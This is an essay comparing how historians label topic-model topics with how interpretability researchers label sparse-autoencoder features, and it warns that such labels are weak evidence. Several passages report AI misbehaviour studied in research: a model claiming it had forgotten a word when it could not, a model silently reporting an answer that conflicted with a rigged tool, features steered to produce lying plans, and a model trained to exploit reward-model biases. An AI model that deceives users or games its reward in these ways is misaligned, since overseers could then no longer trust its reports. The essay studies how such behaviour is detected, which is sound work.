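| Can the model still follow a story about a liar? | Does it still lie where it did before? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model uses one concept for both, unless removing the feature simply damaged the model |
| No | Yes | The feature represents lying as a subject, and the lies depend on something else |
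| Yes | No | The model uses the feature to lie but does not need it to understand lies |
| Yes | Yes | The feature does not represent lying on Freiesleben's definition, unless other features cover for it |

Results like the one in the last row do occur. Freiesleben discusses an image classifier in which researchers matched as many as 37 separate units with the concept "airplane". When they removed units in a follow-up study, the network's performance on the relevant class fell by only about 8% on average. He counts this as evidence against the units representing the concept, though his claim that removing all 37 would probably make little difference is a guess. He is arguing against the belief that single units store human concepts, and he wrote mainly about image classifiers rather than SAEs. He says a network whose units met both conditions would persuade him.

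"Represents" therefore means more in his usage than in the list of four claims above. Anyone who says that a feature represents lying, in his sense, is also making part of the use claim.

### Use and attitude

Turning a feature up shows what it can make a model do, but does not establish what the model uses it for. When Templeton and colleagues set a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its highest observed strength, Claude 3 Sonnet alternated between racist abuse and self-hatred. They add that the model would not necessarily say such things in normal operation, and compare the experiment to forcing it to do something it has been trained to resist. The same caution applies to the plan to lie that the model produced when they turned up the secrecy feature.

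To show that a model uses the "lying" feature, a researcher would have to find ordinary situations in which the model lies and the feature is active at its usual strength. Turning the feature off should then stop the lies without making the model worse at everything else. If the model lies just as often without the feature, the claim that it uses the feature is wrong.

The attitude claim depends mostly on evidence from outside the feature. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had, though its design makes forgetting impossible. A feature for internal conflicts was active just before the answer. When they turned the feature up to twice its highest observed strength, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget things. They present this as a case study in deception. But the feature's activity is also consistent with Sonnet playing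 along, as people do when someone says "forget I mentioned it", or giving a stock reply without any information about how it works.

A case for intention would have to show that the model had the correct information, made false statements in varied situations where they served some end, and stopped when they no longer did. The claim would be doubtful if the model made the same false statement regardless of the consequences, or made it because a user had asked it to play a part. People who think language models cannot intend anything will reject the attitude claim whatever the evidence, but they can still accept the other three.

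Sometimes an alarming feature has an innocent explanation. When Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?", the most active features included one for ghosts, souls and angels and another for artificial intelligence becoming self-aware and threatening humanity. They warn that this does not imply malicious goals, since the model may use a feature about harmful AI to explain that its training made it harmless. Likewise, an honest model would need the concept of lying to answer no when asked whether it ever lies.

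Historians also have to decide how much to infer about a writer's state of mind from a text. Blevins took the rise of the EMOTION topic in Martha Ballard's diary to mean that she wrote more about her feelings, which is a weaker claim than saying they grew stronger. Historians can assume that Ballard had feelings, but researchers who label a neural network component with an emotion can't assume the same of the network.

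### Browsing, discovery and evidence

How good the evidence for a label must be depends on the label's purpose as well as the strength of the claim. In *Words Alone*, Schmidt separates three uses of topic models. The first is browsing. The computer scientists behind LDA mostly present it as a way to search large collections, using topics much like a library's subject headings. Good labels matter a great deal here, but a misfiled document does little harm because the reader skips it.

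Humanists more often want discovery, meaning topics that suggest a new way of looking at their texts. Schmidt accepts this use but wonders how often the unexpected groupings will be helpful rather than "merely surprising". He compares a poorly supervised algorithm to a bad research assistant, who produces occasional insights along with much that is tedious or misleading.

Schmidt worries most about scholars who present topics as evidence in public, because few people can argue back. Suppose someone saw "Istanbul" become common in a chart of word frequencies around 1930 and credited Atatürk's policies with making a minor city famous. A reader who knew Turkish history could point out that English speakers had been calling the city Constantinople. But only people who understand topic models can make informed objections to one, and Schmidt says that presenters usually defend their models by pointing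 to the coherence of a topic's top five words.

Features are even harder for outsiders to criticise, because outsiders may not have access to the model. Ronge and colleagues tested Anthropic's claims on Llama because they had no access to the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet.

In *Discovery and Justification are Different*, Owens (2012) thinks that "anything goes" in discovery. If a strange clump of words sends a historian back to the sources with a new idea, it has been useful. But once the historian offers the clump as evidence, they have to justify the number of topics and the choice of texts, explain how other choices could have changed the result, and defend their interpretation against the alternatives. Owens applies this rule to both scientists and humanists.

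In the comments on Owens's post, Natalia Cecire wrote that she was happy to use topic models for discovery, because they led her back to texts she could read for herself, but that she would want to understand the method "inside and out" before basing an argument on one. Underwood replied that if a method works for discovery but would take a long time to justify as evidence, scholars should just use it for discovery and find their evidence elsewhere. This is good advice for a historian with an archive, but it is harder to follow with a language model. The main other evidence is the model's behaviour, and safety researchers look inside models partly because they worry that the behaviour could mislead them.

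Shadrova doubts that scholars keep the two uses apart. She observes that they often publish topic models as "exploratory" and that later studies seem rarely to confirm or refute them. She fears that readers then come to take these results for established knowledge. She makes an exception for Block and Newman's study of women's history abstracts, which used the diversity of the topics to rebut a claim that their scope was narrow. The rebuttal depended only on that diversity, so the evidence was strong enough.

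### Discovering unknown concepts

Interpretability researchers have a similar debate about what SAEs are good for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that SAEs are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones. Acting on a known concept, such as sycophancy, means detecting it in a text or steering a model to show more or less of it. Simpler methods beat SAEs at both tasks in the large comparisons the paper reviews. In discovery, the researcher starts with a question and uses the SAE to find concepts that help answer it.

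In one of their two main examples, researchers trained an SAE on news headlines, picked out the features that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and used those features' labels as hypotheses. In the other, a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active after the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and further experiments confirmed it.

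Peng and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, there are many good ways to look for a concept someone has already named, but few ways to list candidates nobody has thought of. Second, researchers can check a discovery afterwards. Even if the feature behind a hypothesis about headlines is unreliable, they can test whether headlines with that concept get more readers. In detection, an unreliable feature directly produces wrong answers.

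The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Peng and colleagues drew it to reconcile existing results, and the main study was their own. They also acknowledge that better methods may make SAEs more competitive at detection and steering.

Peng and colleagues list auditing and safety among the fields where SAEs could be useful for discovery, for example by helping researchers find out what undesirable behaviours language models exhibit. They advise against using SAEs to act on known concepts, but the same feature can serve either purpose. A researcher who goes through the features active in an ordinary-looking conversation and is surprised to find "lying" among them is using the feature for discovery. If the researcher then monitors it in thousands of conversations to count the model's lies, or concludes that the model lied in one conversation because the feature was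 active there, the researcher is acting on a known concept.

### Leads and conclusions in safety reports

A safety report can use features for both discovery and evidence. A feature serves as a lead when it prompts researchers to look more closely at a conversation, and as evidence when they cite it to explain what the model was doing there or to reassure readers that the model was doing nothing wrong.

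Defenders of feature labels can reply that a lead needs less evidence than a conclusion, which seems right. Suppose that the "lying" feature flags 50 conversations, and a careful reading finds that 5 of them contain lies that nobody had noticed. The feature is well worth following up as a lead, because finding those lies only requires reading 45 conversations without any. But it is poor evidence that the model lied in any particular one of the 50, since that conclusion would be wrong nine times out of ten.

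Templeton and colleagues present their safety-related features as leads. They write that they have not shown any of them to be useful for safety, only that many seem "plausibly" useful. They hope others will find out whether they are.

The lower standard is appropriate only if somebody follows up the lead and reports the result, including when the lead turns out to be false. It is not enough when a label is used to reassure people that a model is not deceptive. The invented feature missed 210 of 300 passages about lying, so its inactivity is weak evidence that lying is absent. Mistaken reassurance could help a deceptive model get released, which is worse than wasting an afternoon on a false lead.

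Most readers of a safety report cannot follow up its leads, because they have neither the model nor the SAE. They are likely to take "the lying feature was active" as a conclusion, whatever the authors meant by it. Authors who have not followed up the lead could instead write that a feature usually active on text about lying was active in this conversation, and that they do not know why.

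## Ways of choosing a label

The quickest way to name a topic is to look at its top words and write down what they seem to have in common. Linguists who study the practice call this eyeballing, and it takes a few seconds per topic. Scholars probably labelled most published topic models this way, though they seldom describe what they did. Other methods take more effort, such as reading the texts behind a topic, comparing notes with a colleague, or having one language model write a label and another test it.

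### Eyeballing and close reading

Gillings and Hardie (2023), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, compared labelling topics by eyeballing their top words with the slower method of closely reading a sample of the texts. They ran MALLET twice on the same collection, once with very common words such as "the" and "of" and once without them, and used both methods to label the topics of each model.

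Eyeballing gave incomplete or incorrect labels, while close reading gave more detailed and more accurate ones. A topic has no official name to check a label against, so "incorrect" presumably means that the label did not fit the texts once somebody had read them. In this sense, "structuralism" would be an incorrect label for Goldstone and Underwood's "structure" topic.

Labels also depended a good deal on the analyst's specialist knowledge. An analyst has to recognise Manigat and Namphy as Haitian presidents to notice that Blei and colleagues' "Education" topic contains more than education. Differences of perspective were unlikely to show up in the topic model. Suppose half the newspapers in a collection treat a rail strike as a fight for fair pay and the other half treat it as an attack on passengers. "Strike", "union", "pay" and "trains" could head a single topic for both halves. "Industrial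 action" would be a correct label, but a historian would learn nothing from it about the disagreement.

Removing the common words changed the results drastically. Analysts often remove them as routine tidying before they have seen any topics, so this step can affect every label without anyone thinking about it. In *When methods matter*, Gad, Park and colleagues (2026) applied LDA to the risk disclosures in large British companies' annual reports and similarly found that their choices in setting up the model significantly changed the topics and what a reader would infer from them.

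### Whether analysts agree

A follow-up study, Gillings and Jaworska's *How humans and machines identify discourse topics* (2025), shows how far labels can differ. It used MALLET to produce ten topics of ten words each from ten companies' sustainability reports (about 98,000 words). ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 labelled the word lists. Two researchers labelled the same lists by eye, and two others did so after reading concordance lines, which show each occurrence of a word with a little of the surrounding text. A third pair read the reports without seeing the lists and came up with ten topics of their own.

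Gillings and Jaworska then rated each pair of labels from 1 (the same or almost the same) to 3 (quite or completely different). The table gives the average ratings and the labels for one list, "board exxonmobil company gas energy management waste plastic employees development".

| Who chose the label | What they saw | Labels for this list | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | Word lists | "Corporate Energy and Waste Management"; "Energy & Waste Management" | 1.3 |
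| Two researchers | Word lists | "Sustainability management"; "Corporate management around sustainability" | 1.7 |
| Two researchers | Word lists and concordance lines | "Environment and climate change"; "Corporate ethics" | 2.2 |
| Two researchers | The full reports | None, as they chose their own topics | 1.8 |

The researchers who saw some context agreed less than those who saw none. This doesn't make eyeballing the better method, because two people who see only the same ten words have little to disagree about, and Gillings and Jaworska warn that agreement makes a label reliable without making it valid. They prefer analysts to disagree, go back to the evidence and settle on a label together.

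With only two people per method, these averages are rough. The figure for the full reports is also somewhat inflated, because Gillings and Jaworska had to choose how to pair the two readers' topics, and did so in a way that made comparison easier. Even so, one reader's "Money" was paired with the other's "Safety". The concordance readers were at a disadvantage because they read lines from the whole collection, regardless of which topic MALLET had assigned each occurrence of a word to. They could not see how "health" differed between the three topics that included it.

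Both people who read the full reports named diversity as a topic, and nobody else did. Careful labelling cannot recover a subject that is missing from the lists. Gillings and Jaworska suggest that human readers judge a subject by its importance to society as well as how often it comes up.

The language models agreed best, but their labels were bland. Eight of their twenty labels contained "sustainable" or "sustainability", which does little to tell topics apart in a set of sustainability reports. *Topic-Aware Summarization of Lived Health Care Experiences* had the same problem. It used a language model to label topics from people's stories about health care, and one label, which applied to 38 stories, was "Health care experience". The researchers also dropped 14 of the 40 topics because they were hard to label or their labels were redundant. Dropping them is reasonable when the aim is to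 summarise stories, but a reader who sees only the 26 named topics may think the model's output is tidier than it is.

Reading more takes time. The concordance readers had up to 100 lines for each of 100 words, or up to 10,000 lines, from a collection of under 100,000 words. They can hardly have saved much time compared with reading the reports themselves. Gillings and Hardie had predicted that any useful way of interpreting topics would take far more effort.

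Some compromises take less work. *Analysis of Trends in Screening, Assessment, and Monitoring of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* looked at each topic's top 20 words and the ten documents in which it was strongest. Two people checked the labels independently, and a specialist helped to settle disagreements. This procedure would have caught the structuralism mistake, but it would be less likely to catch a label that fits the ten strongest documents and few of the others.

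### Asking people to find the intruder

Before debating a topic's label, one can check whether its words belong together. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced two tests for this.

In the word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but common in another, and has to pick out the intruder. Most people can do this with "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" they can only guess, which suggests that the words have no common theme. Girrbach and Akata later adapted the test for a language model.

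The topic-intrusion test measures whether a model attaches the right topics to a document. A person sees the document's title and opening sentences, along with four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the topics with the largest shares of the document according to the model. The fourth, the intruder, has a share near zero, and the person tries to pick it out. The score is the log of the ratio between the intruder's share and the share of the topic the person picked. A correct pick scores 0. If the intruder has 0.1% of the document and the person picks a topic with 10%, the score is log(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6.

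Chang and colleagues fitted LDA and two related models to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight online workers did each task. In one *New York Times* topic, the top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words. Someone labelling the topic by eye would probably have called it "legislation" and overlooked "taxis". On the other test, workers agreed well with the model about the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but poorly about the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

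Researchers had usually compared topic models by their statistical fit, meaning how well a model predicts the words of unseen documents. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to appear together, usually fitted best. On Wikipedia, with 150 topics, it ranked the words that occurred in unseen articles 852nd on average, against 930th for LDA. But its topics scored worst in the tests with people. Across the models, better fit tended to go with lower word intrusion scores and did not improve topic intrusion scores.

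Part of this may be due to the test, since Chang and colleagues point out that an intruder from a closely related topic can seem to belong. They also suggest that topics become less useful to people as they get finer. Either way, a researcher who chose the model with the best fit could end up with topics that are harder to name. The experiment did not test SAEs, but their training loss also measures fit, so a lower loss is weak evidence that the features are easier to label.

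Neither test requires anyone to name the topic. The top words in another *New York Times* topic were "fireplace", "garage", "house", "kitchen" and "list". The obvious label is "homes", though "list" suggests that the topic came from property advertisements. Someone could find an intruder added to these words without choosing between those two labels. Chang and colleagues conclude that their results support using topics to explore and search a collection, which Schmidt calls browsing.

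### Coherence scores

Paying people to look for intruders is slow, so researchers mostly replaced them with a formula. A coherence score measures how often a topic's top words turn up together in some body of text. One common version gives each pair of words, a and b, the score

log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

where p(a) is the proportion of documents that contain a, and p(a, b) is the proportion that contain both. Suppose that "cricket" is in 20 documents out of 1,000, "innings" is in 15, and 12 contain both. The pair occurs 40 times as often as it would by chance, which gives a score of about 0.83. Words that occur together only as often as chance would predict score 0, and words that never occur apart score 1. The topic's coherence is the average over its pairs.

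The formula gives high scores to words that tend to appear together, whatever the reason. Goldstone and Underwood's topic of common Italian words would probably score well, though it is useless to a scholar interested in what the articles are about.

Hoyle and colleagues (2021) found that a topic model could get the best automatic scores when human judges did not prefer it. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic model or topic twaddle?*, objected that even the human tests behind the scores differ from how people use topic models. They had people write their own labels for topics, as applied researchers do. They found that, for some specialised collections, the standard scores may not identify the most suitable model or the best number of topics.

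*Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) argues that much of the work on better topic models may rest on "uncertain ground", because most claimed advances depend on these scores. The paper compares four neural topic models with MALLET, an older program, on two collections. Judging them by the needs of people who analyse texts, it finds MALLET more reliable. The humanists who stayed with MALLET seem to have chosen the right software.

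### Labels that a language model writes and tests

SAEs have far too many features for people to label by eye, so interpretability researchers automated both the labelling and the test. The standard method comes from Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. It works as follows:

1. A language model sees passages on which the neuron or feature is strongly active, and writes a short description of what they have in common.
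2. A language model that sees only the description reads other passages and predicts, token by token, how active the neuron or feature will be.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

This is better than judging labels by eye, because a label has to support predictions about text that its author did not see. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), reports that scores in the original study were generally very low. Only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more. A low score is hard to diagnose because the neuron may respond to several unrelated things, the description may be poor, or the second model may be bad at guessing activations. A high score may also owe more to the second model's skill at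 spotting patterns than to the description.

A label can also be too broad. Suppose a feature is active only on text about surprise parties and hidden presents, and a language model labels it "secrecy". A better label would be "hiding a pleasant surprise". The table shows some test passages with one number for each, though real scoring uses every token.

| Test passages | Real strength | Predicted from "secrecy" | Predicted from "hiding a pleasant surprise" |
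|---|---|---|---|
| Four about surprise parties and presents | 8, 9, 7, 8 | 8 each | 8 each |
| Six random ones, about weather, football and so on | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Four about a spy, an affair, a sealed court order and an anonymous gift | 0 each | 8 each | 0 each |

If the test uses only the first ten passages, both labels score 0.99. With the last four included, "secrecy" drops to 0.54 and the better label stays at 0.99. Random text is unlikely to include near misses like those four. If one passage in a hundred is about some kind of secret, there is about a 94% chance that six random passages will include none. A label can therefore score very well even when it is far too broad. This matters in a safety report, where "secrecy" would sound much more worrying than birthday presents.

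This seems to happen in practice. Feldhus and Kopf note in their survey that language models often write overly broad or generic descriptions, as ChatGPT and Claude did with the sustainability reports. The description also varies with the wording of the request and the model that writes it. Researchers have begun to use tests that should catch overly broad descriptions. Some measure both purity (whether a description covers only things the feature responds to) and coverage (whether it includes all of them). In the example, "secrecy" has full coverage but not full purity, because the feature is active on only four of the eight passages about secrets. Other tests add distractors to the test passages, for much the same purpose as Chang's intruders.

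### How often people check the labels

A language model wrote the descriptions in 14 of the 16 labelling studies the survey lists. People wrote them in the other two, which studied circuits, or groups of components that work together. Of the 19 studies in a separate list on evaluating descriptions, 10 used the correlation score, 7 involved some human judgement, and 3 tested whether changing a component altered the model's output as the description predicted.

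Feldhus and Kopf say that human evaluation is less common here than in related fields, though seven out of 19 is not negligible. They attribute this to the cost and difficulty of saying what a component with several meanings does, and to a tradition of writing explanations for experts. Even studies that involve people can check only a sample of their labels, since nobody could rate hundreds of thousands.

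When people check a label, they most often read strongly activating passages and rate whether the description is correct and plausible. The language model wrote the description from passages of the same kind, so this is roughly like asking a second person to look over the same word list. The check would catch a label that clearly doesn't fit. It would probably miss "secrecy" in the example above, because every surprise party involves a secret. It could also miss that a "coffee" feature is active on "coffin", as Ronge and colleagues found in one case.

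### Replacing the label with free text

A short label has to cover every passage on which a feature is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses neither features nor labels. Its method produces a few short paragraphs of English for a single activation vector.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives the activation and writes a text, and the reconstructor reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. The text takes the place of an SAE's list of feature strengths. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

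1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Without initial training, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers begin by having another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would need in order to predict the next words. They train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then train the verbaliser with reinforcement learning, giving it more reward for descriptions from which the reconstructor gets closer to the original activations. The reconstructor improves alongside it. Final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

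A text can get a high reconstruction score even if it is false or unreadable. In some early runs without the prepared summaries, the text became gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers worried that the two models might develop a private code, so they paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

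The explanations still contained false claims about the input text, at what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a "substantial rate", and further training did not reduce that rate. The mistakes usually stayed close to the subject. Given a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, an explanation might name a king whom the passage never mentions. Deleting true claims from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims on the right subject did more harm than deleting irrelevant ones. Apparently, a false claim can still help the reconstructor if it is on the right subject. "Secrecy" scored well in the earlier example because it was too general, whereas these explanations can score well while being specific and wrong.

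The researchers advise reading for themes rather than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since these were more often true. They could test this advice only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the passage. Safety researchers most want to know what the model believes or intends, but there is no similar way to check claims about that.

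### Faithfulness and cost

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation might not be faithful to the activation. The verbaliser is a language model, and they cannot tell which part of an activation led to which words. Their main concern is that it could make its own inferences and describe something that was not in the activation. They think SAEs have less capacity for this because SAEs apply only simple operations. The request for the initial summaries also asks Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about. They concede that this "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

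They therefore use the explanations mainly to generate hypotheses, which they check by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible cue in the question, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They confirmed this when they found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

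Another case shows that free-text explanations still need interpreting. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method supported part of their account, that the model had worked out 491 in advance, but this does not rule out deception. A less careful reader could have quoted the word "deception" without considering what it meant here.

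Free text can express ideas for which an SAE has no feature. In one test, automated auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training. One such bias was giving recipes higher scores when they included chocolate. An SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, the idea that linked the model's quirks. The natural language explanations did mention that idea, and auditors that used them could find the root cause without seeing the training data.

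However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, whose training had included invented documents about these biases. Its text may therefore reflect what it learned from those documents rather than the activation it was given. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what is wrong with the model, but it matters to anyone who cites the text as a reading of what the model was processing at that moment.

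The method also takes a lot of computing. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors. Each activation yields about 500 tokens of explanation, so a transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the most the researchers consider practical, would produce about five million. People will read only a small part of that and will have to choose which part, as they do with features.

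*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". "Thoughts" is also a label, and a stronger one than the technical paper supports, since that paper can't rule out that the verbaliser supplied some of the content.

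## Checking a label against weak cases and other contexts

People usually choose a label after seeing only the strongest cases of a topic or feature, so an obvious test is to look at the weaker ones. This is hard with a topic, because its weaker cases are thousands of words ranked by probability, too many to take in at a glance. In *Words Alone*, Schmidt got round the problem by running a topic model on material he could see all at once.

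### Ships' logs on a map

Climatologists have digitised the logs of many nineteenth-century voyages, which record a ship's position each day. Schmidt treated each voyage in a collection of American logs as a text, and each day's position, to a tenth of a degree, as a word. A ship that spent two days docked in Boston produced a text of two identical words. This gave him about 11,000 texts and 600,000 words, which he ran through MALLET as if they were English.

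The program had no information about which positions were close together, but Schmidt could plot every position in a topic on a map. He expected a coherent topic to look something like a route or a region. With 25 topics, several matched the major whaling grounds of the period, and he thought the method worked "far better than it has any right to" on such data.

A model with nine topics also looked reasonable at first. Schmidt then marked each topic's ten most common positions in red, the equivalent of a list of top words. One topic covered voyages home from Calcutta and Bombay, but nearly all its red points were in the Straits of Malacca. Another stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro, but its red points suggested the Gulf of Mexico. Labels based on the red points would have been in the right part of the world but too narrow.

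A third topic combined the shipping route between England and the American east coast with whaling in the Pacific. Seven of its ten red points were on the Atlantic route and none were in the whaling grounds, although those grounds seemed to make up a substantial part of the topic. Schmidt writes that he might have labelled it "transatlantic shipping". Anyone who charted the topic under that name would have counted whalers near Hawaii as Atlantic merchant ships.

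Whalers presumably spread their days over a wide stretch of ocean, so none of their positions ranked high. Something similar could happen in texts. If a topic mixes a subject always described in the same few words with one described in a varied vocabulary, words from the first will fill the top of the list.

Schmidt calls the experiment an extreme test and has no doubt that topic models do better on language. He thinks a coarser grid or different settings might have helped. Specialists in information retrieval also knew that such mixed topics, or "chimeras", were common. They had published automatic ways to look for them, but most humanists were not using those tools.

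### A topic that changed in 1959

In his other experiment, Schmidt fitted 125 topics to the 3,500 longest articles in *PMLA*, the journal that Goldstone and Underwood had modelled. One topic had the top words "grant state twain language foreign bs teachers". He thought a reader could plausibly take it to be about education and nationalism in the late nineteenth-century United States.

MALLET records which topic it assigned to each occurrence of each word. Schmidt could therefore split the topic's words into two equal halves by article year, which put the boundary at 1959, and make a new list for each half.

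| Period | Top words | Apparent subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1959 | grant, state, bs, ba, teachers, language | Land-grant universities and their degrees |
| After 1959 | twain, language, mark, clemens, foreign | Mark Twain, whose real name was Samuel Clemens |

"BS" and "BA" were the third and fourth most common words in the earlier half but ranked 115th and 570th in the later half. Schmidt suspects that coincidences helped to join the two subjects. MALLET ignores capital letters, so it treats the "grant" in "land-grant" as the same word as the surname of Ulysses Grant, whose autobiography Twain helped to publish.

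A historian who plotted this topic by year would get a single line that tracked writing about universities in the earlier years and about a novelist in the later ones. The fitted topic would not show this change, because LDA gives a topic the same word probabilities in every document.

Schmidt says he chose this topic because it was one of the worst. The code in his *Code Appendix for "Words Alone"* correlates the counts of each topic's ten most common words in the two halves, then sorts the topics by that correlation. He also plotted twelve topics at random from the 70 or so, out of 125, that were in English by a rough test. These looked better but still changed somewhat. One was about Italian matters throughout, but the British Museum featured heavily in it before 1924, and Dante and Petrarch did afterwards.

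He also used MALLET's default settings and the first model it produced, which he says surely made the problems worse. He defends this by saying that nobody exploring a collection would spend long adjusting the settings. That seems fair, but the experiment shows only that an easily made model can contain topics like this, not how common they are in a carefully made one.

### Reading the whole range of strengths

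Schmidt's experiments suggest that researchers can check a label by reading cases from the whole range of strengths and splitting the material by setting. Both checks can be applied to features with little adaptation, since an SAE gives every feature a strength on every token.

Take an invented feature that is active on 10,000 passages. Somebody sorts them by strength and judges whether the label fits.

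| Passages | Number | Share that the label fits | Number that the label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| The next strongest | 900 | 60% | 540 |
| The rest | 9,000 | 10% | 900 |
| All | 10,000 | about 15% | 1,535 |

A person who reads the top 20 passages will find about one that doesn't fit and will probably be satisfied with the label, even though it fails on about 85% of the 10,000 passages. Reading 50 passages drawn at random from each of the first three rows would give a rough estimate of how often the label fails. Drawing 150 at random from the whole set would be less useful, because only one or two would come from the strongest hundred.

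Which percentage matters depends on the claim. If a safety report states only that the feature was active in a conversation, the best guess from this table is a 15% chance that the label fits. If the report also gives a strength in the middle group, the chance is 60%. The 95% applies only to activations as strong as those used to choose the label. When a report names a feature, the number readers most need is therefore its strength relative to its usual range.

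Counting passages also treats a barely active feature the same as a strongly active one. Suppose the average strengths in the three groups are 10, 4 and 0.5. The label then covers

(95 × 10 + 540 × 4 + 900 × 0.5) / (100 × 10 + 900 × 4 + 9,000 × 0.5) = 3,560 / 9,100

or about 39% of the feature's total strength. This is a fairer figure if weak activations have little effect on the model, but that is itself something to establish.

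Anthropic's researchers had expected some trouble of this kind. In a 2023 paper that Ronge and colleagues quote, they wrote that some mixed meanings "may be hiding in low activations".

### One neuron in four collections

The best-known evidence that a label can change with the setting comes from BERT, an older model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns sentences into rows of numbers and was not built to hold conversations. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave it 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, other Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each neuron they examined, they read the ten sentences from a given collection that activated it most.

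On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the Wikipedia passages, they began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Any one of these lists would support a confident label, but the three labels would be unrelated.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Two people read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top tens for neurons, against 14% of the random selections. But they also both found one in 82% of the top tens for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor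 evidence that a neuron is a more meaningful unit than any other direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the ten furthest in any direction are often close together and share a subject. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in one collection need not resemble those in another. The third cause they give is that people see patterns that are not there.

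The strongest cases in one collection can be weak by the standards of another. When the researchers compared the top ten sentences from pairs of collections, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of pairs. In the rest, every top sentence from one collection had a weaker activation than every top sentence from the other, so a top ten drawn from the pooled collections would have included only the stronger set. Examining each collection separately can therefore reveal weaker cases as well as different ones.

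Some directions did keep a meaning across all four collections. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four, which is a small share but far more than chance would produce in four collections at once. The test uses the full range of activations and doesn't require anyone to label the neuron.

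The study looked at neurons in BERT's final layer, with one activation for each sentence. SAE features are supposed to be cleaner than neurons, so the figure of 2.5 patterns does not transfer to them, but the advice to try several collections does. Templeton and colleagues trained and displayed their features on general text without conversations, whereas a safety report is mostly about conversations. Suppose that, of the 1,000 strongest passages in the invented example, 950 come from websites and 50 from chats with a model. The label might fit 630 of the website passages (66%) but only 5 of the chats (10%), so the combined figure of 64% would be no guide to how well it fits the chats.

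### Cases on which a feature is silent

A researcher who reads only passages on which a feature is active will never find the passages it misses. Finding those requires starting from the concept. Schmidt did something like this when he followed the word "represent" and its variants through his *PMLA* model. Before 1960, MALLET mostly assigned them to a group of three topics. The leading topic was "criticism meaning literary" in the 1960s and 1970s, and "language narrative text trans" from 1980. A chart of only one of these topics could give the impression that scholars had dropped the idea of representation or just discovered it, when they had been using the word all along, though Schmidt allows that the idea itself may have changed.

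SAEs have a similar problem with a known cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) tested features on spelling, where the right answer is clear. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most tokens that begin with S, so anyone would have labelled it "starts with S". But it was not active on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead.

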